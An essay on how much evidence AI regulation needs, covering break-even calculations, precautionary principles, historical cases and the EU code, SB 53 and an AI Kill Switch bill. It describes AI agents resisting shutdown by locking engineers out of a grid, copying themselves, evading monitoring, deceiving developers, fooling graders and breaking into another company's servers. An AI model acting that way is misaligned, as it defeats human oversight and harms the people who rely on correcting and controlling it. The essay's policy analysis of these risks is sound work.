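They answer two objections. The first is that fifteen duties are a burden, and they reply that the largest developers have already promised to do the most demanding ones. This overlooks that small companies have made no such promises, and that at least one of the duties does more than create paperwork. It would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, which could cost the loser a great deal. The second objection is that information will lead to stricter rules. They reply, convincingly, that it will do so only if it persuades legislators, which is the purpose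 of evidence.

The two camps agree more about process rules than their slogans suggest. In 2024 seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Li, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, in which they ask for a high standard of evidence only where a policy is "highly committal". Casper and colleagues criticise the paper for vague proposals and for leaving out five authors' ties to technology companies, but they too want careful analysis before a government restricts what developers may do. SB 1047 was hard to classify because it both required safety plans, which is a process rule, and imposed liability for harm.

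### What counts as evidence

Medicine often reserves the word "evidence" for randomised trials and similar studies. Bommasani and colleagues think AI is too immature for that standard. They want governments to consider historical comparisons, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. They write that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode.

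The example is true, but it makes modelling in general look more reliable than it is. The prediction rests on well-tested physics, as do astronomers' estimates of asteroid impacts. So did ExxonMobil's early climate projections, which later proved 63 to 83 per cent accurate. A model of how an AI agent will behave in five years has no such support. A legislator who hears that "the simulations show" a loss of control should ask which real measurements the model has already predicted correctly.

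Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has money at stake, draws the opposite conclusion from the same immaturity. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argues that the law already covers every computer system, and that governments should add to it only once they understand the marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of older technology. He mentions two failed alarms. Many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but far more powerful models had since been on sale for years with little effect. Others expected faked videos to swing the 2024 US presidential election, but he found no meaningful example.

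These are fair points against anyone who thinks an alarm is evidence by itself, and Bommasani and colleagues also recommend focusing on marginal risk. They disagree with Casado about what to do while that risk is unknown, and an example they both use shows why. Casado cites internet worms, programs that spread from computer to computer, as a new risk that rightly changed policy. Bommasani and colleagues describe the first one, which a student, Robert Morris, released in 1988 to count the machines on the internet. He lost control of it, and within a day it had infected 5 to 10 per cent of them. Researchers had been describing the internet's weaknesses for over a decade. A court convicted Morris under an existing law, which supports Casado's view that old rules apply to new technology, but the weaknesses remained because too much of the network by then depended on the original design.

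A writer at Planned Obsolescence who fears an AI catastrophe still defends strict scientific norms. The writer compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are informative, because admitting them would lead to more errors. Science is slow for the same reason. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, and scientists took about eighty years to agree. The writer accepts such delays in general, and suspects that looser standards would produce vaccine bans sooner than sensible AI laws. For AI, though, the writer thinks the delay might get everyone killed, and hopes that a consensus can form as fast as the technology develops.

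People who want lower standards of evidence for AI regulation pay too little attention to that worry about vaccine bans. A legislature can't easily reserve a lower standard for the scenarios that deserve one. But the comparison with courts also suggests a solution, since courts require less evidence for actions that do less harm when mistaken. For example, police need less evidence to search a house than a jury needs to convict its owner.

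### The break-even probability

The same idea can be put in numbers. Let p be the probability of a disaster over some period if the government does nothing, and L the loss it would cause. A rule costs C over the same period and averts a fraction r of the expected loss. Without the rule the expected loss is p × L, so the rule saves r × p × L. It pays for itself if

r × p × L > C

and dividing both sides by r × L gives

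p > C / (r × L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Economists use this kind of calculation when they can't put a figure on how likely a benefit is. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates, and assume a loss of $1 trillion.

| Rule | Cost (C) | Share of loss averted (r) | Break-even probability | Cut in probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must report incidents | $0.1 billion | 2 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 0.01 percentage points |
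| Developers must test their systems | $1 billion | 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.1 percentage points |
| Development must stop | $200 billion | 50 per cent | 40 per cent | 20 percentage points |

The last column restates the same condition. If a rule works by making the disaster less likely, r × p is the probability of disaster without the rule minus the probability with it. This difference must exceed C / L.

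On these figures, a senator who puts the risk at 2 per cent and one who puts it at 20 per cent should both vote for the reporting duty and the testing duty, and against stopping development. Their tenfold disagreement about the risk does not change how either should vote.

A low cost is not enough to justify a rule. If officials file the incident reports without reading them, the reporting duty might avert only 0.1 per cent of the loss, which would raise its break-even probability from 0.5 to 10 per cent. Supporters of reporting duties therefore need evidence too, including evidence of who will use the reports and how.

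A government that already requires testing should also consider what a halt would add. The halt costs $199 billion more than testing. If the 50 per cent of the loss it averts includes everything testing would have prevented, it averts another 40 per cent of the loss. The break-even probability for adding a halt is therefore about 50 per cent, compared with 40 per cent where testing isn't already required.

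A scenario is not reliable evidence of r, because its writer decides whether the off switch works. Legislators usually argue about p, but evidence that a rule would work can matter just as much, and engineers can often collect it without waiting for a disaster.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but a government can also wait and learn. Suppose the risk is either 90 per cent or 10 per cent, with equal chances, and a year of research would reveal which. The average risk is 50 per cent, so halting development today passes the test, with an expected gain of $250 billion − $200 billion = $50 billion. If the government waits, it will order the halt only in the high-risk case, where the gain is $450 billion − $200 billion = $250 billion. That case has a 50 per cent chance, so waiting has an expected gain of $125 billion.

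This assumes that nothing terrible happens during the year. If half of the avertable loss would occur before the research finished, a halt ordered afterwards would save $225 billion at a cost of $200 billion. Waiting would then be worth only $12.5 billion, so the government should act at once.

Irreversible harm justifies early action, but a rule can also do irreversible harm, for instance if the best researchers emigrate and never return. The choice depends on which mistake would be harder to undo. Waiting for more evidence helps only if somebody is collecting it in the meantime, which strengthens the case for the duties that Casper and colleagues propose.

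Rules can do harm that their supporters leave out of C. Newsom feared that SB 1047 would give the public a "false sense of security". Suppose the risk is 5 per cent and a testing duty cuts it by half a percentage point. If developers who pass the tests become careless and add half a point back, the public has paid $1 billion and the risk is still 5 per cent. A strict rule may also protect the largest companies from smaller competitors, who can't afford the lawyers they would need to comply.

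The size of the loss is the most troublesome estimate. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, its risk must be at least 40 per cent to justify halting development. For a loss of $100 trillion, a risk of 0.4 per cent is enough, while for a loss of $100 billion, a halt would not be worth its cost even if the disaster were certain. People who disagree about whether the worst case is a ruined economy or the end of humanity will therefore disagree about a halt even if they agree on every probability.

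A government needs some way to decide which possibilities to consider before it calculates anything. If human extinction is an infinite loss, as some would say, the break-even probability falls to zero, and any rule that reduces the risk at all is justified, whatever it costs. But a halt to AI could also conceivably prevent scientists from stopping a plague that then kills everyone. That loss would be infinite too, so the same calculation would justify both halting AI and speeding it up.

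### Which bare possibilities deserve attention

Precautionary principles are meant to guide decisions when nobody knows the probabilities. *Regulating AI* (2026) describes one of many versions, which shifts the burden of proof to the people promoting a technology, who must show that its benefits justify spreading it. Developers of AI agents would find this requirement hard to satisfy if it were applied strictly, since they can't prove that a system will never resist a shutdown.

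*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), a paper on AI welfare, discusses a more modest version. It calls for fairly cheap precautions once the probability that an AI can suffer passes a threshold. But people who are deeply uncertain about that probability can't tell which side of the threshold they are on. The break-even test has the same problem.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for the claim that an action is wrong only because it might have some terrible result. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he imagines that a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events. But not building the bridge might also lead to one, and there is no reason to take one possibility more seriously than the other. Introducing a new species of earthworm is different,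 because its effects are much more uncertain than those of not introducing it. Hansson considers this asymmetry necessary, but not sufficient, for taking such a possibility seriously. He also asks whether the proposal is really new, whether its effects would stay limited in space and time, and whether it would disturb a complex system that is in balance.

In one scenario, an electricity company puts an AI agent in charge of a regional grid, and the agent copies itself elsewhere and blocks the engineers who try to stop it. The scenario passes Hansson's test fairly easily. Installing the agent creates a danger that leaving it out does not. Software has run grids for decades, but software that finds its own way round obstacles is new. Copies could spread beyond the region, and a grid is a clear example of a complex system in balance.

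A much vaguer claim isn't enough to justify a regulation. For example, "If our country doesn't build superintelligence first, a hostile one might enslave us" has an obvious counterpart, "If our country builds superintelligence first, it might enslave us." Either may be true, but neither is an argument for anything until somebody gives a reason to think it more likely than the other.

Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), is more specific about when to plan for the worst case. He would choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only if decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about the potential gains from taking the risk, and face an unacceptable outcome if it goes wrong. He also requires the outcomes to be realistic. In the grid example, the company gains little by denying its engineers a manual override, so Gardiner's principle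 favours having one. It does not clearly favour stopping AI development, because many people care a great deal about the medicines and wealth they hope to gain from it.

The word "realistic" is the weak point, since it sounds like a claim about probability. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) offer a way to define it in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Several of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. They accept that a society can't spend resources on every imaginable danger, and they sort dangers by the quality and direction of the evidence instead of by probability. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. Three raters judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and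 whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

Uuk and colleagues rated six properties "weakly plausible", which here means that the supporting evidence has serious flaws, not that the danger is unlikely. They rated autonomous replication, an AI's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running, "speculative" because the two studies of it conflicted. They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible" because the evidence leaned against it. No study did well on whether its results would hold in real use, and the studies covered systems only up to mid-2025. One of the six properties was reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in how people score it, and Uuk and colleagues found it unconfirmed under natural conditions. The July 2026 agents that spent days trying to fool a grader seem to provide that confirmation.

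The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might cause serious harm, forbids everything, including regulation and doing nothing, because each carries risks. People think the principle gives guidance only because they notice some risks and overlook others, such as the blackout that a better-run grid would have avoided. The manual override also carries a risk, because an intruder could use it to cut the power.

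Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to weaker versions of the precautionary principle, which say only that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction, and he supports special precautions against catastrophes. In practice, his argument favours rules whose worst case is mild. An override with a good lock can fail in one region for a few hours, and engineers can improve it. The worst case for a permanent worldwide ban on AI research is much harder to limit.

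### From reporting duties to prohibitions

These tests and the break-even formula point towards a scale on which the evidence required rises with the harm a mistaken rule would do.

| Rule | Evidence that should be enough | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to inform | A coherent mechanism that passes Hansson's test, and someone able to use the information | Report any agent that leaves its test environment |
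| Duty to test and prepare | Signs of the mechanism in real systems, even in staged tests | Show that operators can stop an agent that runs pumps or power lines |
| If-then rule | The same signs to adopt it, and a stated observation to set it off | If an agent switches off its monitoring, it loses outside access until independent testers confirm a fix |
| Limit on one use | Realistic tests or incidents in similar work | Keep agents out of direct control of a power grid |
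| General prohibition | Good evidence that disaster is likely, that milder rules would fail, and that a ban would work | Stop training more capable models |

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that the evidence dilemma can't justify "broad, undifferentiated restrictions based on speculative claims alone". It concludes that governments should act on the best evidence available, state what they don't know and revise their rules as they learn.

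The scale includes if-then rules, which a legislature adopts now but which impose duties only after someone makes an observation the rule specifies. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, traces the idea to METR, to the researchers Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, and to the British government. In Karnofsky's main example, the observation is that a model can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The developer would then have to ensure that a determined user couldn't get such advice from the model, and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the model.

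A sceptic and a pessimist can both vote for a rule that takes effect only after a specified observation. The sceptic expects that the observation will never come and the rule will impose almost no burden, while the pessimist gets protection without a new political fight at the worst moment. *Transformer* points out that a law begun only after a warning might take another two years.

People still disagree about who should write the conditions. Some want companies to make voluntary promises, and others want governments to set the conditions. *Transformer* supports a compromise in which the law requires companies to write their own conditions and keep to them, as SB 1047 would have done. The compromise suits a period when nobody knows the right tests, but it gives a company a reason to choose conditions its next model won't meet. An outside body with the power to reject weak conditions would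 help.

A more serious problem with the scale as a whole is that it requires the most evidence for the strictest rules, but the dangers that might need those rules are the hardest to gather evidence about. To learn whether an agent can spread across the internet and evade everyone, a researcher would have to let it try. Uuk and colleagues call this a ceiling on feasible evidence, and they advise regulators not to apply one threshold to every kind of risk. If an if-then rule requires a full demonstration before it takes effect, the demonstration may itself cause the disaster. Tests may also miss the danger because, according to Bengio and colleagues, models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use. Even a clear sign helps only if someone understands it, as OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach showed.

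Legislators can reduce the problem by tying rules to earlier and milder signs, such as an agent that switches off its monitoring in a test, but this will produce more false alarms. Suppose each alarm leads to a temporary restriction that costs $2 billion, and only one alarm in ten is real. The restrictions then cost $20 billion for every real alarm, so the rule is worthwhile only if acting on a real alarm saves more than that.

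Some disasters might give no earlier signs for regulators to act on. A writer can always add that the machine behaved perfectly until the day it struck, and then no test could count against the story. Exempting such scenarios from the need for evidence would reward writers for making their stories less testable, and whoever wrote the plague story could claim the same exemption. Without an exemption, though, the scale offers little protection against a real danger of this kind beyond general preparations, such as manual controls and staff who know how to use them. Whether that is too little depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept, which is a value judgement.

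## Scenarios that entered laws and government programmes

Governments have sometimes acted on an imagined disaster before a real one occurred. In two American cases, enough records survive to check how much the story contributed to the government's response. One case began with a film about a military computer that nearly starts a nuclear war.

### *WarGames* and the president's question

In *WarGames* (1983), the US military has put a computer in charge of its missiles. A teenager looking for new video games dials into it by accident and starts what he thinks is a game, and the computer tries to play it with real weapons. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David the day after it opened. According to *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016), Reagan described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress at a White House meeting the following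 Wednesday. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on protecting the government's computers and telecommunications.

Vessey could answer quickly because other people had already studied the problem. In 1967 Willis Ware, who headed RAND's computer science department, had warned that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network and browse its files. Vessey passed the president's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked for the National Security Agency (NSA). Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he reasoned that others could do the same to the United States. This was heuristic use at its best,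 because Reagan asked a question to which the answer could have been no, and the government acted on what Vessey and Latham knew independently of the film.

*WarGames* was also unusually well researched. Its writers doubted that a stranger could telephone a military computer, so they asked Ware, who had helped design the software for NORAD's computer. He told them that some officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends. This makes the film slightly better evidence than *The Terminator*, since the *WarGames* writers might have changed the break-in if Ware had called it impossible. But Reagan couldn't tell from watching the film which parts an expert had checked, so he still needed to ask Vessey.

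### What the documents confirm

Kaplan's account relies on interviews with participants and on papers in the Reagan Library. The directive itself, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), doesn't mention the film or a computer that acts on its own, at least in the parts the government has released. It cites extensive exploitation of electronic systems by foreign nations and the possibility that terrorists and criminals could do the same. A film about a rogue machine therefore led to a policy on break-ins, the part of the plot for which officials had evidence.

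A CIA file from September 1983 contains an early draft of the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), and a cover note on how the draft was written. A National Security Council staff member had set up a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on telecommunications, and the group first met on 29 August, less than three months after Reagan's question. The note includes a warning that adding computers changes the directive's scope considerably. This fits Kaplan's account, since the film would have been a reason to add them. But officials updating the 1977 policy in 1983 had good reasons to add computers anyway, and the file doesn't mention the film either.

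Later retellings don't provide independent support. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the case one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy, but takes the story from Kaplan's book. Congress isn't a fully independent check either. The GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) found that the directive broadly matched a House subcommittee's recommendations, but that subcommittee had opened its own hearings in September 1983 with a clip from *WarGames*. According to the historian Stephanie Schulte, quoted in *Is this a game, or is it real?*, every major American news organisation asked officials whether the plot could happen. The film very probably got the question asked sooner and at a higher level, but nobody can show that there would have been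 no directive without it.

Vessey's answer established that intruders could get in, but not who should keep them out. The directive gave the NSA's director a leading role. Kaplan writes that this put the agency in charge of securing every computer in the country, including those of businesses and private citizens, but the text provides only for encouraging, advising and sometimes assisting private companies. Even so, Representative Jack Brooks objected to giving such a role to an agency that was barred from spying on Americans, and he got Congress to pass a law overriding the directive.

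### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

The second case is Dark Winter, the smallpox exercise of June 2001 that exposed the shortage of hospital beds. In its script, terrorists infect 3,000 people in three American cities. Tara O'Toole, Michael Mair and Thomas Inglesby, who helped create the exercise, defended its assumption of ten new infections per case in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002). They had looked at European outbreaks started by infected travellers and relied on those most like their scenario. The players also received a worst-case forecast of three million cases in the fourth generation of the disease and a million deaths, if nobody contained it.

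The forecast of three million is 3,000 multiplied by ten three times, so it depends heavily on the rate. The table shows the same calculation with the range that Gani and Leach estimated, 3.5 to 6, and with the rate of 3 that Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (2001).

| New infections per case | Second generation | Third generation | Fourth generation |
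|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Dark Winter) | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 6 | 18,000 | 108,000 | 648,000 |
| 3.5 | 10,500 | 36,750 | about 129,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |

Milton Leitenberg, a specialist in biological weapons, criticised the exercise in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) for using a rate well above the historical average. That rate is easier to defend for the second generation of cases, who catch the disease before doctors have recognised it. By the fourth generation, smallpox would have been all over the news for weeks, and people would surely have stopped mixing as usual. Meltzer and colleagues, whose model included vaccination and quarantine, thought a stockpile of 40 million doses should be enough.

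In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about 500,000 military personnel and about 500,000 volunteer health workers against smallpox, and later to offer the vaccine to as many as ten million other health and emergency workers. The armed forces, which could order their members to be vaccinated, had vaccinated about 450,000 people by the end of May 2003, as John Grabenstein and William Winkenwerder reported in *US Military Smallpox Vaccination Program Experience* (2003). The CDC counted 39,213 civilian vaccinations by the end of that year, less than 8 per cent of the 500,000 health workers in the initial plan. The vaccine had known side effects, some recipients developed inflammation of the heart, and Congress didn't pass a law to compensate injured volunteers until April 2003.

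Dark Winter, which people often credit with the smallpox vaccination programme, may well have influenced officials, but the public record doesn't show how much. Randall Larsen, who helped create the exercise, briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on biological weapons nine days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the CDC had already ordered 40 million doses of a new vaccine in September 2000, nine months before the exercise. The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 and the fear that Iraq might hold the smallpox virus were also strong motives. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the CDC on the programme, complained in *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) that the government had never properly explained its reasons.

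Using Dark Winter to find out that hospitals had no spare beds was a heuristic use. Citing its million deaths as a reason to vaccinate people in advance was an evidential use, and a poor one, because the designers had produced the number by multiplication and the exercise contained no estimate of how likely an attack was. Advance vaccination needed such an estimate because the vaccine would certainly injure some people, while an attack might never come. Bush said he had no information that one was imminent. In *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* (2003), Samuel Bozzette and colleagues weighed the vaccine's harms against the likelihood of an attack. They favoured vaccinating health workers unless an attack was very unlikely, but the general public only if a large attack was likely.

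### Loss of control in three AI rules

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and the proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act all mention loss of control, a disaster that hasn't happened, but they use the scenario for different purposes.

| | EU code of practice | SB 53 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary; one way to comply with the EU's AI Act | In force since January 2026 | A bill in a House committee |
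| Main companies covered | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million | Companies that offer others a system whose computing power would cost over $100 million, and that earned at least $500 million from it the year before |
| What the scenario does | Defines a risk to assess | Defines a risk to assess and triggers reports | Triggers reports and federal orders, and justifies a standing duty to be able to shut down |
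| Highest penalty | Under the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |

### The EU code's duty to write scenarios

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires every company that signs its safety chapter to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It lists possible causes of loss of control, including deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

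For each risk, the company must write "systemic risk scenarios" in suitable number and detail. It then has to gather outside information, test the model, and use the scenarios to work out how the harm could happen. Finally, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and compares the result with limits it set beforehand. A scenario about a model copying itself to rented servers can't establish the risk by itself, so the company's engineers have to find out whether the model can do that, much as Vessey had to look for an answer to Reagan's question.

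The procedure depends on the companies' good faith. The code doesn't specify how many scenarios are suitable, so a company that imagines only mild failures can give itself easy tests. Companies can also state their estimates in words such as "low", which are hard to prove wrong.

Regulators could check whether the duty works by comparing companies' scenarios with the serious incidents they later report. If most incidents happen in ways no company had written down, the scenarios aren't helping. The incidents of 2026 support including loss of control among the four compulsory risks. The case for including it would weaken if outside testers gave capable models real tools and tempting goals for several years and hardly ever saw one resist correction or evade monitoring.

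The code names four risks as a minimum, and signatories must also look for further risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. This is a reasonable answer to the objection, sometimes raised, that a rule written around one imagined plot will miss every other kind of failure. A company in a hurry may treat the four risks as the complete list, but that would breach the code.

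### SB 53's definition of catastrophe

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

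- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing such risks. The plan has to cover risks from models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

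The law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The term also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

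These thresholds exclude a lot. Suppose an agent running a regional power grid blocks the engineers for three hours and causes $40 million of damage. If nobody is injured and the agent deceives nobody, its developer does not have to report a critical safety incident, even though the state would presumably want to know about it. Similarly, if a model's mistakes killed three people in each of forty separate accidents, 120 people would die, but no single incident would reach 50 deaths. Events like these would show that the definition misses what the law is meant to prevent. It would also be a sign of this if outside researchers found hundreds of cases of agents exceeding their authority while the state received almost no reports.

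California's legislature anticipated part of this criticism. It acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review key definitions every year and recommend changes. These reviews help if the law covers the wrong companies, but they don't address forty small accidents unless the legislature changes its definition of a catastrophe.

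### The AI Kill Switch Act, read closely

Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident* introduces the federal bill with a joke about *The Terminator*. The bill itself mostly deals with ordinary administration. The version of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) that Representative Lieu's office posted would require covered companies to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. They would also have to report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it.

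Four kinds of event count as covered incidents, if they happen outside structured testing:

- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from monitoring or from a shutdown mechanism
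- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs.

The first kind doesn't require a rogue AI. An employee who ignored a shutdown order to protect the company's sales would fit it equally well.

The last kind is much broader than it sounds, because the bill's general definition covers any case in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The bill's examples include subverting a monitoring mechanism and the system getting unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes this kind as a risky action that the developer didn't intend, but the general definition doesn't mention risk. Read literally, it would include a chatbot that had learned to flatter people so that they kept talking. The bill also uses the word "scenario" for something that has actually happened,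 which is odd.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and then order the company to take proportionate action. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but must obey in the meantime. The request fails if the Secretary of Homeland Security doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. The company would still have to report the flattering chatbot, but the proportionality requirement should stop an official from shutting down a whole model because of it.

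### Would the bill reach the cases behind it?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The posted draft is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement and three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The breach may therefore explain when the bill was introduced and the attention it received, but not most of the drafting. In August, Lieu argued on television that advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

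The bill might not have covered the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill exempts structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the breach began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's critics could reply that the test stopped being a test when the agents entered another company's servers, and that a few of the agents ran on a public model. The bill also defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a "controlled environment", which this one was not. Still, a law about runaway systems should make clear whether it covers their best-known example. The revenue condition may create another gap. If it applies to each system separately, a model released this year would be exempt during its first months because it earned nothing the year before. The department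 could close that gap, because the bill lets it revise the definitions.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute makes a more basic criticism in Reason. He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a power to deal quickly with cyber intrusions, and he expects companies to meet the official standard and stop there. OpenAI's missed warnings before the July breach give his first point some support, since a shutdown order can't help until someone notices the problem. His second point is harder to judge because a minimum standard could also lead companies that now do less to do more.

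Lieu's answer doesn't depend on a rogue AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control order because it thought the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models couldn't prevent catastrophic cyberattacks, and the models went offline. Lieu objects that the government had to improvise with a trade rule and had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. This is a good argument for a standing duty, because staged restrictions would help against criminal users as well as rogue agents.

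The bill's emergency power doesn't fit Lieu's example, though. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the posted text allows an order only after a covered incident has occurred. In June the government feared future attacks by people. Inadequate safeguards are not one of the four kinds of incident, so on Lieu's account the Secretary could not have issued an emergency order. The bill would have the department consider requiring companies to have graduated measures ready when there is a credible risk, but it doesn't expressly let the government order those measures at that stage. Lieu and Moran could let the government order mild, temporary restrictions when there is evidence of a credible risk, and keep full shutdowns for incidents that have happened.

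Lawmakers still have time to change the bill, H.R. 9917, which was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to chair their caucus, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended on 3 January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that a kill-switch requirement was among the ideas circulating in Congress, but that members had not agreed which ones should become law.

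A drill would be the best test of the standing duty. The department could ask a company to stop one of its systems at an agreed hour, with customers such as hospitals switched to their backups, and measure how long the shutdown took and what else failed. If copies on other companies' computers kept running, or the shutdown did more damage than the incidents it was meant to stop, the duty should be reconsidered. The officials in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise would have wanted such results before their first meeting. The posted text doesn't require a drill, and it provides for an audit only after an emergency order. It also exempts what companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders would struggle to find out how many reported incidents were false alarms.

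## Who decides how seriously to take a scenario

Taking a scenario seriously involves several decisions, though people often argue as if it were only one. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether an incident had occurred, but other people would already have chosen which kinds of incident the law covers and how severe each must be. President Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Yet on 29 September 2026 he signed an accord in which six AI companies promise to keep their models from hacking other people's systems. These positions can be consistent, because someone who thinks a disaster very unlikely may still want an easy precaution against it.

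### Four decisions

Suppose a government is considering the scenario of the AI agent that locks engineers out of a regional power grid. People have to make four decisions about it:

1. **Which scenarios get written.** Somebody chose this one over, for example, an agent that quietly overcharges poor households for years.
2. **How probable the scenario is.** This is a question of fact, even if nobody can answer it well.
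3. **How much evidence is enough.** A minister might act on a staged test, or insist on waiting for an incident.
4. **What to do.** The government could require a manual override, ban such agents or leave the matter to the electricity companies.

The choice of scenarios can mislead people even if every scenario is reasonable. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, built a set of AI scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The centre's staff discarded the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

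They also left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. They did this "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That makes sense for people looking for problems to prepare for, but a minister who reads only the finished set will see large-scale misuse in every scenario with powerful downloadable models, and may mistake this for a forecast. The centre gave no probabilities that could correct the impression.

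Outside readers can widen a set of scenarios. The centre consulted 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, and excluded people working in the industry. In the first drafts, an arms race between the United States and China always led to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that the two countries might settle into a long standoff instead, so the centre wrote both endings.

### Inductive risk

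In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Scientists can't settle that question just by collecting more evidence, because how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want much more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

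In an invented example, companies want to connect 1,000 AI agents to water pumps, and 10 of the agents are dangerous. Inspectors have a test but must choose its pass mark, which is a value judgement.

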